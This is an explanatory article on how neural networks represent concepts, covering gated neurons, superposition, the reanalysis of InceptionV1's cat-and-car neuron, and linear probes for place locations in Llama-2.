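# Finding the combinations of neurons that represent a concept in a neural network

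## Neurons, directions and what order means

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function made up of many small units called neurons. Each neuron turns a set of incoming numbers into one outgoing number. Training adjusts the weights on the connections between neurons until the network's outputs fit its training data. No engineer decides what each neuron will respond to, so interpretability researchers try to work that out afterwards. A long-standing problem is finding where a network represents a concept, meaning anything people can name, such as a city, a language or the plural.

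The easiest case would be one neuron per concept. A San Francisco neuron, for example, would be active whenever San Francisco comes up and inactive otherwise. Researchers have found some neurons that come close to this, but for many other concepts the best match they have found is a weighted pattern over many neurons, each of which also takes part in other patterns. How far this holds for current language models has been in dispute since October 2026. Both sides use the same few terms, most of which need only arithmetic to explain.

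### A neuron and a layer

A neuron multiplies each incoming number by a weight, adds the products and passes the sum through a fixed nonlinear function. The result is the neuron's activation on that input. A common choice of function is ReLU (rectified linear unit), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. *Neuron Interpretation* (Feucht and Bau, 2024) gives an example with three neurons that all receive 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6. The first has weights 0.34, −0.02 and 1.01, so its sum is 0.068 − 0.008 + 0.606, or about 0.67. The second neuron's sum is 1.57. The third has only negative weights and its sum is about −3.02, which ReLU turns into 0.

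These three neurons form a layer: they receive the same inputs and compute side by side. Their activations in a list, (0.67, 1.57, 0), are the layer's activation vector, and the next layer takes that list as its input. (In many image networks a "neuron" is a filter that the network applies at every place in the picture, so it produces a map of activations and not just one number. The logic is otherwise the same.)

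### The residual stream and the gated neuron

Large language models are mostly transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a running vector for each token. This vector is the residual stream. In Meta's model Llama 3.1 8B it is 4,096 numbers long. Each of the model's 32 layers contains an attention block, which carries information from one token's position to another's, and an MLP block (multilayer perceptron), which works on each position separately. Neither block overwrites the vector. Each one computes something from it and adds the result back in, so that the stream is a running sum, which Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, write as

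stream after layer *i* = stream after layer *i* − 1 + attention output + MLP output.

After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a score for every possible next token.

The neurons are inside the MLP blocks, 14,336 to a layer in Llama 3.1 8B. In Llama, Gemma, OLMo and most other current models they are gated neurons, which are slightly more complicated than the textbook kind. A gated neuron has three weight vectors. With *x* for the residual stream vector (after a rescaling step), Gerstner and Schütze (2026), in *GLUScope*, give the neuron's whole contribution in one line:

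Swish(*w*gate · *x*) × (*w*in · *x*) × *w*out

The dot stands for the dot product, which multiplies two lists entry by entry and adds up the products. The neuron computes two dot products with the stream, one using its gate weights and one using its input weights. Swish(*z*) = *z* / (1 + e^−*z*) is a smooth function similar to ReLU. It stays near *z* for large positive numbers and near zero for large negative ones, but dips below zero in between, to a minimum of about −0.28. The product of the first two factors is the neuron's activation. The third factor, the output vector, is fixed, so the neuron can only add a positive or negative multiple of that vector to the stream.

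Suppose the gate reading is 3 and the input reading is −2. Swish(3) is about 2.86, so the activation is about −5.7 and the neuron subtracts 5.7 times its output vector. If the gate reading is −1 and the input reading is again −2, Swish(−1) is about −0.27, and the two negatives multiply to a small positive activation of 0.54. The four possible sign combinations can occur on quite different inputs. Gerstner and Schütze examined a neuron in the last layer of the model OLMo-7B whose output vector points towards the token "again". In 67.7 percent of cases, its gate reading was positive and its input reading negative, so it made "again" less likely. The next word in the strongest of these cases was usually an adverb such as "meanwhile" or "instead". Both readings were negative in 17 percent of cases. In the strongest of these, "again" was already a likely continuation, for instance after "once",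 and the neuron made it more likely. A researcher who looked only at the largest positive and negative activations would have missed this, because the largest positive ones occurred when both readings were positive, and Gerstner and Schütze saw no obvious pattern in those cases.

For this reason, it helps to explain the two signs of a neuron's activation, its poles, separately. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, show a Llama neuron whose gate opens only when the activation is negative, so it adds the reverse of its output vector. That reversed vector promotes the token "John" in two unrelated prompts, one about who wrote the fourth Gospel and one about a password cracker called John the Ripper. The choice of which pole to call positive is arbitrary, though. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from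 Their Input-Output Functionality*, point out that flipping the signs of the input weights and the output vector together leaves the neuron's behaviour unchanged.

### What "order" can mean

All the neurons in a layer compute at once, so the layer doesn't represent a concept by firing them in a particular order. The representation depends on which neurons are active and how strongly, much as a chord on a piano depends on which keys are pressed and how hard.

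"Order" within a layer means position in the list of activations. The activation vectors (3, 0, 1) and (0, 3, 1) contain the same three numbers, but they are different patterns. In the first, neuron 1 is strongly active and neuron 2 is inactive, and in the second the reverse is true. The next layer applies different weights to neurons 1 and 2, so its output will generally differ between the two patterns.

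The numbering of neurons is arbitrary. For example, with the activation vector (0.67, 1.57, 0) from above, a neuron in the next layer with weights (2, 1, 5) has the sum 2 × 0.67 + 1 × 1.57 + 5 × 0 = 2.91. If neurons 1 and 2 swap places along with all their weights, the vector becomes (1.57, 0.67, 0), the next neuron's weights become (1, 2, 5), and the sum is still 2.91. The same follows from the formula for gated neurons, because an MLP block's output is a sum over its neurons, and a sum does not depend on the order of its terms. A layer of *n* neurons can therefore be numbered in *n*! ways (six for three neurons) without changing the function. When Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) plotted small networks neuron by neuron in *Toy Models of Superposition*, they chose the order by hand.

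The number in "neuron 2,760" gives the neuron's position in one trained network, so researchers can use it to find the same neuron again. In a second network trained from different random starting weights, neuron 2,760 has no particular relation to neuron 2,760 in the first. To find the original neuron's counterpart, researchers have to match neurons by what they do.

The residual stream allows much more freedom than renumbering. One could mix all its positions together with a rotation, undo the rotation in every set of weights that reads the stream, and get an identical model, so nothing marks out position 17, for example, as a natural thing to study. Neurons are different because the nonlinear function acts on each one separately, and a rotation could not be undone afterwards. Elhage and colleagues call such a set of axes a privileged basis. A privileged basis makes it sensible to ask what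 a neuron represents, but does not guarantee a tidy answer.

Order in time also matters across layers and tokens. Layers run one after another, so an activation in layer 10 can depend on layer 9 but not the reverse. In a typical language model, each position can use information from earlier tokens but not later ones, and the model writes one token at a time. The same neuron has a separate activation at every token. It could be inactive at "San" and strongly active at "Francisco", because attention has carried over the information that "San" came before.

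### Reading a direction

A direction is a fixed list of weights, one for each neuron in a layer or each dimension of the residual stream. Its reading is its dot product with the activation vector. For example, the direction (0.8, −0.6, 0) has a reading of 2.4 on the activation vector (3, 0, 1) and −1.8 on (0, 3, 1). A large positive reading means the direction's pattern is strongly present. Researchers usually scale directions to length 1, as here, so that the readings of different directions are comparable.

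A single neuron is also a direction, with a weight of 1 on itself and 0 on every other neuron. "One neuron per concept" and "a weighted pattern per concept" therefore both represent concepts as directions, and which fits a given network better has to be tested. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* reports that for AlexNet, an early image classifier, principal components (the weighted combinations of neurons along which the activations vary most) gave explanations that were more complete and easier for people to understand than those from single neurons.

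The linear representation hypothesis holds that networks store concepts as directions. Under this hypothesis, a network represents several concepts at once as the sum of vectors along their directions, and the length of each vector represents the intensity of its concept. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) distinguishes a weak version of the hypothesis, in which some concepts are represented this way, from a strong version, in which all are. Much evidence supports the weak version, but the strong version has failed in some models. Some concepts, such as the days of the week, form a circle that no single direction can capture.

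### Three concepts in two neurons

Two directions at right angles have a dot product of zero, so a network can read either without interference from the other. But *n* neurons can have only *n* directions that are all at right angles to each other. If there are more concepts than neurons, the network either leaves some out or uses directions that overlap.

The smallest useful example has three concepts, A, B and C, in two neurons, with their directions spread evenly at 120 degrees:

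A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87), C = (−0.5, −0.87)

When A alone is present, the activation vector is (1, 0). Reading all three directions gives 1 for A, −0.5 for B and −0.5 for C. The readings for B and C are interference, caused by the overlap between the directions. ReLU sets negative values to zero, so it removes this interference and leaves the correct answer. By symmetry, the same holds for B alone and C alone, but the readings are wrong when concepts occur together.

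| Present | Neuron values | Readings for A, B, C | After the cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| A and B | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| A, and B at strength 0.4 | (0.8, 0.35) | 0.8, −0.1, −0.7 | 0.8, 0, 0 |
| A, B and C | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When A and B are both at full strength, each one's reading falls to half. If concepts were only ever fully on or fully off, a lower threshold could still detect both. It would not help in the next case, where the weaker concept's reading disappears, or in the last, where three present concepts look the same as none.

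In the example, neuron 1 is positive for A and negative for both B and C. Neuron 2 does not respond to A, but it goes up for B and down for C. A researcher who studied only neuron 1 would find that it responds to three unrelated concepts (making it a "polysemantic" neuron), although each concept has a definite direction.

Superposition is the hypothesis that real networks do this on a large scale, storing more features than they have neurons by using overlapping directions. Elhage and colleagues introduced toy models that show how it can arise. In their experiment, each input was a list of artificial features, and each feature was zero with some fixed probability and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The network compressed the list into a shorter vector and then rebuilt it, with errors weighted by each feature's importance. With 20 features, five dimensions and features that were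 nearly always active, the network kept the five most important features at right angles and dropped the other fifteen. As the features became rarer, it stored more than five, at first by placing the less important ones in pairs pointing in exactly opposite directions, and later in more elaborate arrangements. For three equally rare and equally important features in two dimensions, the triangle above is the best possible arrangement; five rare features in two dimensions formed a pentagon. A version of the network without ReLU at the output never stored more features than it had dimensions, however rare they were, because without the cut-off every overlap adds more error than storing the extra feature removes.

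Overlap does harm mainly when features are present at the same time, so rare features can overlap with less harm. Suppose each of the three concepts above is present half the time, independently of the others. Then 57 percent of the inputs that contain any concept contain at least two. If each is present one time in a hundred, the figure falls to about 1 percent, and the network can represent a third concept with very little interference. The toy networks also tended to keep features that often appeared together at right angles to each other, and to make features that never appeared together share space.

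In these first experiments, the storage layer had no nonlinear function, so its "neurons" were arbitrary axes and one could rotate the triangle to any angle. When Elhage and colleagues added a ReLU to that layer, the features lined up with the neurons. With ten features and five neurons, common features each had their own neuron, and as features became rarer, more of the neurons represented several features.

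None of this proves that superposition is the reason real neurons are hard to read. The hypothesis gained ground partly because of an image-model neuron that responded to both cats and cars, but a neuron can be polysemantic without superposition, as *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* explains. If two neurons represent two concepts along the directions (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71), both neurons respond to both concepts, but the directions are at right angles, so the concepts don't interfere. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, the essay that reopened the dispute in October 2026, argues that the field misread its best-known examples. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, takes a position in between: superposition probably does occur in the residual stream, where the need for space is greater, but having it in the MLP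 neurons as well would create too much noise. The toy models show that superposition is possible and is useful under certain conditions, but they don't show whether a given layer of a given model meets those conditions.

### Four tests of a match

Suppose a researcher has found a pattern that seems to represent San Francisco. Two measures test whether the pattern and the concept occur together. Specificity is how reliably the concept is present when the pattern is active, and sensitivity is how reliably the pattern is active when the concept is present. (Machine-learning papers usually call these precision and recall, and "specificity" has a different meaning in medicine.) For example, take 10,000 passages, 100 of which are about San Francisco. If a pattern is active on 50 passages and 45 of those are about the city, its specificity is 90 percent and its sensitivity is 45 percent. A pattern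 that is active on all 10,000 has a sensitivity of 100 percent but a specificity of 1 percent, so a high score on one measure is not enough to show a good match. Both measures also depend on how strong an activation has to be to count and on the comparison text, since passages about Oakland make a harder test than passages picked at random.

The quickest way to guess what a pattern stands for is to look at the inputs that activate it most. This tests specificity only at the very top of the activation range, and it regularly misleads people. Sharkey and colleagues describe a study of the language model BERT in which human annotators gave the same direction very different meanings depending on which dataset the examples came from. They also note that this method often produces plausible explanations for arbitrarily chosen directions.

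Even a pattern with excellent specificity and sensitivity might be a by-product that the rest of the network doesn't use. To find out, researchers have to intervene. One way is ablation, in which they switch a neuron or feature off and measure what changes. In an image classifier that Feucht and Bau discuss, removing a single "snow" unit cut accuracy on ski resorts by 9 to 10 percent. Setting an activation to zero is a simple way to switch a neuron off, but if the activation is usually −2, zero is itself an unusual value and can disrupt the network for reasons unrelated to the concept. Arora and colleagues therefore mainly use mean ablation, which replaces the activation with its average over a dataset.

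Ablation can also miss neurons that matter, because networks can produce the same behaviour in more than one way. Shone and Dunlap found that it usually takes changes to many neurons before a model gets a fact wrong, so a small effect from one neuron does not show that the neuron is irrelevant. To test a whole set of neurons, Arora and colleagues ablate everything outside the set and check that the behaviour remains, then ablate the set itself and check that the behaviour disappears. A set that passes only the first check is enough to produce the behaviour, but something else in the network can produce it too.

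Steering, the opposite intervention, raises or lowers the pattern to test whether behaviour changes as predicted. In an image generator, switching on "door" units made the network draw extra doors, but only where a door made sense and never in the sky. Such a result shows that the pattern can cause the behaviour, but not that the network normally produces it that way. Strong enough steering also moves the activations well outside their range on ordinary inputs.

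A neuron can also be better at detecting a concept than at steering a model towards it, or the reverse, for a more basic reason. In the formula for a gated neuron, the weights that read the stream are separate from the vector that the neuron adds back to it. A neuron might respond to Ireland and add a vector for Dublin. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that neurons steered models about as well as trained methods did, but usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Gerstner and Schütze also describe "depletion neurons", which detect a direction and then subtract it from the stream. Such a neuron could have perfect specificity and sensitivity for a concept, yet turning it up would give the model less of that concept.

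## The image-model neuron that responded to cats and cars

Much of the early evidence for superposition in real networks came from InceptionV1, a 2014 image classifier that sorts photographs into the 1,000 categories of the ImageNet dataset. It is large enough to be useful, but with around 10,000 neurons it is small enough that a team could hope to study them one at a time. A team at OpenAI set out to do so, and *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) described the first results. Most of the neurons they studied made sense, but neuron 55 in layer 4e (4e:55) responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. It became the best-known example of a polysemantic neuron. In October 2026 Cammarata, by then at the AI company Goodfire, argued that the team had misread it.

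### Three ways to read a neuron

The simplest way to investigate what a neuron responds to is to look at the photographs that activate it most, but this doesn't show which part of the picture activates it. A neuron that is most active on photographs of boats might respond to hulls or to open water.

Feature visualisation gets around this by making a picture from scratch. It starts from random noise, calculates how a slight change to each pixel would affect the neuron's activation, and adjusts all the pixels to raise it. It repeats this many times, until the picture activates the neuron very strongly. *Playing with Vision Embeddings* (Jensen, 2026) applies the same idea to a newer model that turns any image into 384 numbers, adjusting the pixels until those numbers are close to a chosen target. Without further constraints, the result is often a psychedelic texture. Researchers therefore usually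 require the picture to have the same effect when they shift or crop it, which makes it easier to recognise. Olah and colleagues valued the technique as a test of what causes a neuron to activate, since it adds things to the picture only because they raise the activation.

The third method is to look at the neuron's connections. Its incoming weights show which earlier neurons excite or inhibit it, and its outgoing weights show which later neurons it affects.

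The best case for all three is a family of neurons in layer 3b, early in the network, that respond to curves with a radius of about 60 pixels. Each responds to a curve at a different angle. Feature visualisation produces curves, and the photographs that activate each neuron most contain curves at the right angle. Olah and colleagues also drew artificial curves, and the neurons responded as expected. When they rotated a photograph, one neuron's activation gradually faded and the neuron for the next angle took over. The incoming weights show how each neuron detects curves. It gets positive weights from simpler detectors of the same angle, laid out along the shape of the curve, and negative weights from detectors of the opposite angle. Later neurons for circles and spirals use the curve neurons' output. The team also set all the weights by hand according to this explanation, and the handmade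 neurons behaved much like the originals. *Curve Detectors* also examines photographs at different levels of activation, and concludes that any second function of these neurons would have to be rare.

Few neurons have had this much attention. In *Zoom In* the interpretation of 4e:55 rests mainly on feature visualisation.

### A cat, a car and some dogs

The synthesised pictures for neuron 4e:55 contained cthe eyes and whiskers of a cat, furry legs and shiny car fronts. Olah and colleagues rejected the idea that the neuron was responding to "some commonality of cars and cat faces". They saw neurons with several unrelated meanings as a serious obstacle to their approach. If two connected neurons have five meanings each, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections between meanings, and nobody can interpret those connections one by one.

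Their second example was a circuit. Layer 4c has a neuron that detects cars by combining wheels at the bottom of its field of view with windows at the top. In the next layer, the car neuron's output seemed to spread over several neurons that mostly detected dogs, rather than feeding into another car neuron. Because the network had already separated cars out before mixing them with dogs, Olah and colleagues thought the mixing was in some sense deliberate, not a failure to tell the two apart. They explained it as a way to save neurons. Cars and dogs seldom appear in the same place, so a later layer could work out which was present from the pattern of activations, and the network would not need a separate car neuron at every layer. They called this superposition.

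The circuit is stronger evidence of superposition than the neuron. It seemed to show a feature moving from one neuron into an overlapping pattern over many, whereas a neuron can be polysemantic without superposition. But the neuron was easier to explain to outsiders. *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, presents the neuron as the puzzle that the theory of superposition was meant to solve.

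### A neuron for Spider-Man

A year later, the same group found neurons that were much easier to interpret in CLIP, a model OpenAI had trained to match pictures with captions. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh et al., 2021) compares these neurons with a cell in a patient's brain that responded to photographs of the actress Halle Berry, drawings of her and her written name, but not to other people. The paper's equivalent in CLIP is neuron 244, near the end of the model, which responds to photographs of Spider-Man in costume, comic-book drawings of him and the written word "spider". By contrast, InceptionV1's neuron 483 responds to photographs of people's faces but hardly at all to drawings of faces.

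A comic-book drawing and the word "spider" in black type have almost no visual property in common, but an idea connects them. This is why researchers were willing to call neuron 244 readable even though its inputs look less alike than a cat and a car do. The neuron also responds to photographs of ordinary spiders, so its specificity for Spider-Man would be poor on a set of pictures with plenty of tarantulas. People forgive this because spiders and Spider-Man are obviously related.

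CLIP also has no dedicated neuron for most people. Goh and colleagues found no neuron for Jennifer Aniston, for example, but they found one for the television series *Friends* that responds to her. To represent her in particular, the model has to combine that neuron with others. One model can therefore contain both readable neurons and meaningful combinations of neurons.

### The V shape and the camera

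Cammarata accepts that 4e:55 responds to cat faces and car fronts, but says it does so because both contain a V, a sharp shape that opens outwards. A fox's pointed face, jets of flame and the V-shaped spray from a fireboat also activate the neuron. Cammarata then looked at the negative pole, the images that push the neuron's value down most, and found round faces, balls and wheels. (Because InceptionV1 uses ReLU, the negative pole is visible only in the sum before the cut-off.) A neuron that goes up for sharp angles and down for round shapes looks much more like a detector of geometry than of two kinds of object. *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见* (2026), on the Chinese technology site Leiphone (雷峰网), describes the reanalysis in some detail.

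Cammarata attributes the old interpretation largely to a bias in feature visualisation. ImageNet contains many cats and dogs, and the network responds strongly to their features. The synthesis procedure changes the image in whatever way raises the activation fastest, so whiskers and fur appear even if the neuron mainly responds to the shape underneath. To reduce this bias, Cammarata tuned the constraints so that the synthesis stayed closer to the way real photographs activate the neuron.

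The same bias could explain the dogs in the car circuit. Feature visualisation changes a picture in small steps, each of which increases the neuron's activation. Once the picture has begun to look like a dog, each further step makes it more like a dog, so a neuron that responded to both dogs and cars in some shared pose would probably still yield a picture of a dog. Cammarata used AI agents to trace the signal through the circuit and ablate parts of it, and concluded that the supposed dog neurons respond to things that face the camera and have matching left and right sides, such as a car seen head-on or a dog looking into the lens. According to 雷峰网, these neurons send signals to both car circuits and dog circuits in later layers.

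Cammarata adds that no later neuron recovers the car from the combination, although the original interpretation required one to. The team had shown only this one circuit of its kind, and Cammarata knows of no other published example.

### Networks retrained at other sizes

The late layers of InceptionV1 were hard to interpret in general, and researchers had found almost no interpretable neurons in the last layer. Two reinterpreted examples would not explain this. Cammarata blames the architecture, and tested this by training a more modern network of similar size on the same data. According to DeepTech深科技's *AI黑箱要被AI破解了* (2026), the network was a ConvNeXt, a design with residual connections, which let information skip past a layer. In this network, 99 to 100 percent of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret.

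Cammarata then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Superposition is supposed to be a response to lack of space, so if it were common, the small networks should have far more neurons with unrelated meanings than the large ones. Cammarata reports that the networks were broadly readable at every size but differed in how much each neuron covered. A small network might have one neuron for many kinds of car, while a larger one might have separate neurons for particular kinds.

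In a harsher version of the test, Cammarata cut layer 3b of the original architecture, which contains the curve detectors, from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network from scratch. InceptionV1 has no residual connections, so information cannot bypass the layer. The ten neurons did not become random mixtures. One responded to curves and rings in general, replacing ten former detectors for particular angles, and two others responded to various circular shapes.

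Cammarata explains the neurons that still look mixed by "recursive generalization", in which a neuron extends its responses during training from one thing to something related, and repeats this step by step. In an example that 雷峰网 gives, a neuron for yellow rapeseed flowers extends to other yellow things and to round things, then to dogs in flower fields, and eventually to broccoli. Someone who saw only the flowers and the broccoli would call the neuron polysemantic. Cammarata says the idea first appeared in a little-noticed part of the paper on CLIP's neurons, and the step from spiders to Spider-Man is a short example. To check the idea on InceptionV1, Cammarata retrained the original architecture, including its muddled deep layers, followed the least readable neurons as they developed, and found that they had also extended their responses to related things.

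Even if a neuron came to respond to both rapeseed and broccoli through a series of sensible generalizations, you can't tell from its activation alone which one is in the picture. But if Cammarata is right about recursive generalization, knowing one thing the neuron responds to is a good clue to the others. Under superposition it would be almost no help, since things share a neuron because they rarely interfere with each other.

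### How good is the V?

The V-shape explanation covers the fireboat, which "cat faces or car fronts" does not. It also suggests why the neuron responds to the fronts of cars in particular, since the wheels are in full view from the side and round shapes reduce its activation.

People can find a shared shape in almost any two objects once they start looking, so an explanation fitted to the images that activate a neuron also has to predict its response to new ones. This explanation makes some fairly risky predictions. A flat-faced Persian cat should activate 4e:55 less than a Siamese with a narrow, pointed face. Rounding off the corners of a car's bonnet should lower the activation. A plain drawing of a V should raise it, even without a cat or car in it. If a tabby's eyes and whiskers still activate the neuron strongly after every sharp angle is removed, the explanation is at best incomplete.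 Cammarata had AI agents write new test inputs for language-model neurons from an explanation alone, and the same design would suit this case.

The V-shape explanation doesn't clearly account for the neuron's response to furry legs. Two legs can form a V, usually upside down, but the more orientations and proportions count as a V, the less the explanation rules out. Rotating the test images, as Olah and colleagues did for curves, would show which orientations the neuron responds to.

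Feature visualisation generally produces whiskers because they raise the neuron's activation, so it is too quick to dismiss them as an artefact, although the procedure might exaggerate them or combine them in ways that never occur in photographs. The neuron may respond to whiskers only because they fan out in a V, or it may respond mainly to the V and a little to cats as well. We can't tell which from the picture alone.

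The neuron's incoming connections could help show whether the shared V is a coincidence. *PURE* (Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that divides a polysemantic neuron into several "virtual" neurons according to which earlier parts of the network activate it. If cats and cars both reach 4e:55 through the same detectors of angles and edges, the method should have little to divide. If cats arrive through neurons for eyes and fur while cars arrive through neurons for metal and headlights, the shared V would look more like a coincidence. DeepTech深科技 reports that Cammarata examined the neuron's connections in both directions, so the new reading is not based only on another look at the photographs.

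### What this means for superposition

If the V-shape explanation passes every test, the field loses its favourite illustration of a polysemantic neuron. We would learn little about superposition, because the neuron was never good evidence for it. Cammarata's reinterpretation of the car circuit matters more. If it is right, the field also loses what was supposed to be a direct observation of superposition in a network that wasn't built to demonstrate it.

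The superposition hypothesis could still be true even though its first example was wrong. Besides the toy models, there is evidence from InceptionV1 itself. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) applied sparse autoencoders, which are networks that learn to rebuild activation vectors from a few active features out of a large set, to the model's early layers. It found curve detectors that had been missing from the family of single neurons, and split some polysemantic neurons into features with narrower meanings. The missing curves are weak evidence, since a curve at an in-between angle would partly activate the neurons on either side, and a weighted sum of those two could detect it without superposition. The split neurons are harder to explain without superposition. However, Cammarata found that features from sparse autoencoders responded several times more broadly than the original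 neurons, which is a reason to doubt that the method always produces more specific features.

The experiment with ten neurons is also less decisive than it looks, because the theory doesn't clearly predict that a shrunken layer 3b would fill up with overlapping features. The toy networks used overlapping directions for rare features, but curves are in nearly every photograph. Shrinking a late layer would be a better test, since a feature there might stand for one breed of dog and be absent from almost every image. This is why the small networks in the 300-fold range are better evidence than the ten neurons. The last layer of a full-sized network is a fairly easy case, by contrast, because it has roughly as many neurons as there are categories to tell apart. InceptionV1 has 1,024 neurons there for 1,000 categories. This supports Cammarata in a different way, because a shortage of neurons doesn't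 obviously explain mixed responses in a layer that had enough for one per category.

Critics object more strongly to the essay's claims about language models, which Chris Potts of Stanford considers little more than a hunch, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026). The argument is considerably stronger for InceptionV1. Cammarata has given a plausible alternative explanation for both of the original examples and shown that changing the architecture, without adding neurons or data, can make a late layer readable.

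Even when each neuron is interpretable, a layer can still represent a concept as a combination of neurons. Because InceptionV1 has no residual connections, information from layer 4c must pass through every layer in between to reach a later car neuron. If the layer after 4c has no neuron for cars alone, it must represent the car as a pattern over several neurons. On the 2020 interpretation, this pattern was more or less arbitrary, and the dog neurons were convenient for storing information about cars. On Cammarata's interpretation, each neuron contributes something that makes sense by itself, such as that the object faces the camera. Either way, a researcher has to read several neurons at once to tell whether the layer represents a car.

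## Reading a city's location from labelled examples

If a layer represents a car or a city as a pattern over several neurons, the most direct way to find each neuron's weight in that pattern is to start with the concept. Researchers collect texts that are about San Francisco and texts that aren't, record the network's activations on all of them, and calculate which weighted sum of the activations best separates the two groups. This is a supervised method, because the examples are labelled. Sharkey and colleagues contrast it with reverse engineering, in which researchers first take the network apart and then try to work out what each part does. Starting from labels is quick, and researchers know what the pattern is supposed to mean, but the pattern can also include anything that tends to occur with the label.

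### Difference in means and linear probes

The simplest version is the difference in means. Average the activation vectors of the San Francisco texts, average those of the other texts, and subtract:

*v* = mean(San Francisco texts) − mean(other texts)

A linear probe also reads a weighted sum, but it gets its weights from training. For an activation vector *x* it computes

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(*w* · *x* + *b*))

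where *w* is a list of weights, *b* is a constant and *p* is the estimated probability that the text is about San Francisco. Training adjusts *w* and *b* until *p* is close to 1 for the San Francisco texts and close to 0 for the others. The network's own weights stay fixed throughout.

Take an invented layer with three neurons. Neuron 1 responds to Californian cities, neuron 2 to fog and neuron 3 to cooking.

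| Text | Activations | *v* · *x* | *w* · *x* + *b* |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco, first text | (3, 2, 1) | 7 | 1 |
| San Francisco, second text | (4, 1, 1) | 8 | 1 |
| San Francisco, third text | (2, 3, 1) | 6 | 1 |
| Los Angeles | (3, 0, 1) | 5 | −1 |
| Fog in London | (0, 2, 1) | 1 | −2 |
| A recipe | (0, 1, 4) | −3 | −3 |

The mean of the San Francisco texts is (3, 2, 1) and the mean of the others is (1, 1, 2), so *v* = (2, 1, −1). Readings along *v* average 7 for the first group and 1 for the second. The natural cut-off is halfway between, at 4, but it misclassifies the Los Angeles text. The probe with the widest gap between the groups has *w* = (1, 1, 0) and *b* = −4, and it classifies all six texts correctly. Its *p* is 0.73 for each San Francisco text and 0.27 for the Los Angeles text.

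A trained probe doesn't necessarily find the direction that a concept adds to the activations. Suppose San Francisco adds (1, 0) to the activations of two neurons, and capital letters add (1, 1) but are equally common in examples with and without San Francisco. The best classifier has weights (1, −1), which cancel out the effect of the capitals. The difference in means is (1, 0), which is what San Francisco adds. Marks and Tegmark describe this problem in *The Geometry of Truth* (2023). They found that the difference in means separated true statements from false ones about as accurately as trained probes did, and that changing the activations along it affected the models' output more than changing them along the probes' directions did.

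Six texts are far too few for either method. A probe on a vector of 4,096 numbers has enough parameters to fit almost any labelling of 4,000 texts perfectly, including a random one. Its accuracy is therefore meaningful only on held-out examples, which are not used in training.

### A map from 39,585 names

Location is a harder target than a yes-or-no concept, because the label is a pair of numbers (for San Francisco, 37.8 degrees north and 122.4 degrees west). Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, tried to read it from Meta's Llama-2 models, which are now several generations old. They collected the names and coordinates of 39,585 places around the world, including cities, lakes and buildings, and ran each name through the model by itself. At each layer they recorded the residual stream at the name's last token. They then fitted one set of weights for latitude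 and one for longitude, choosing the weights that minimise

Σ (true coordinate − *w* · *x*)² + λ‖*w*‖²

The second term penalises large weights, which makes it harder for the probe to memorise individual places. This is called ridge regression.

They measured success by R², the share of the variation in the coordinates that the predictions explain. Perfect predictions score 1, and always guessing the average scores 0. On held-out places, the probe for the largest model (70 billion parameters) scored 0.91 for the world. On separate sets of places, it scored 0.86 for the United States and 0.36 for New York City. Accuracy rose over the first half of the layers and then levelled off. A more powerful, nonlinear probe raised the world score only to 0.93, so a weighted sum captures nearly everything the nonlinear probe found.

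Gurnee and Tegmark recognized that the map might come from the probe rather than the model. If the model has a direction for each country, a probe can multiply each one by that country's average latitude and add them up. Its predictions would look like a map even if the model represented only which country each place is in. To test this, they left one country at a time out of the probe's training data and measured the fraction of all predicted points that were closer to a place's true location than the prediction for that place. For the 70-billion-parameter model, this error rose from 0.07 to 0.16, compared with 0.5 for random guessing. The probe tended to put the missing country in roughly the right direction from the others but at the wrong absolute position. Gurnee and Tegmark considered this weak evidence for a map, since a hierarchy of regions that cross national borders could produce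 the same result.

### How much of the map is in the names

Two re-examinations in 2026 used the same places and found that much of the score doesn't require a language model. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, predicted the coordinates from the spelling of each name, using counts of short letter sequences. This alone gave an R² of 0.61 for the world. Some names are easy: Gurnee and Tegmark note that about a quarter of theirs included a state or province, as in "Iowa's Dallas County". Garg therefore treats 0.61 as a floor and asks how much of the remaining distance to 1 the probe covers:

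(0.91 − 0.61) / (1 − 0.61) = 0.77

So the world result holds up, although it is less impressive than 0.91 suggests, but the New York result does not. The best published probe scored 0.36 on New York, which is within the margin of error for spelling alone (0.33, with a range of 0.29 to 0.37). Borough names and street numbers could explain the probe's entire score.

*World Properties without World Models* (Barenholtz, 2026) used static word vectors, fixed lists of numbers that summarise which words each word tends to appear near. Probes on the average vector of the words in a place's name reached 0.50 to 0.59. Llama-2 does clearly better, but mostly by putting places in the right country. Getting the country right is nearly all it takes to score high, because about 96 percent of the variation in latitude and 97 percent in longitude is between countries. Always guessing the average position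 of the places in the correct country would beat every probe in either study.

R² is therefore a poor measure of whether a model has a detailed map. In one of Barenholtz's comparisons, the probe on the smallest Llama-2 model had an R² of about 0.9, but for half the places it was off by more than 750 kilometres, which is farther than Los Angeles is from San Francisco (about 560 kilometres).

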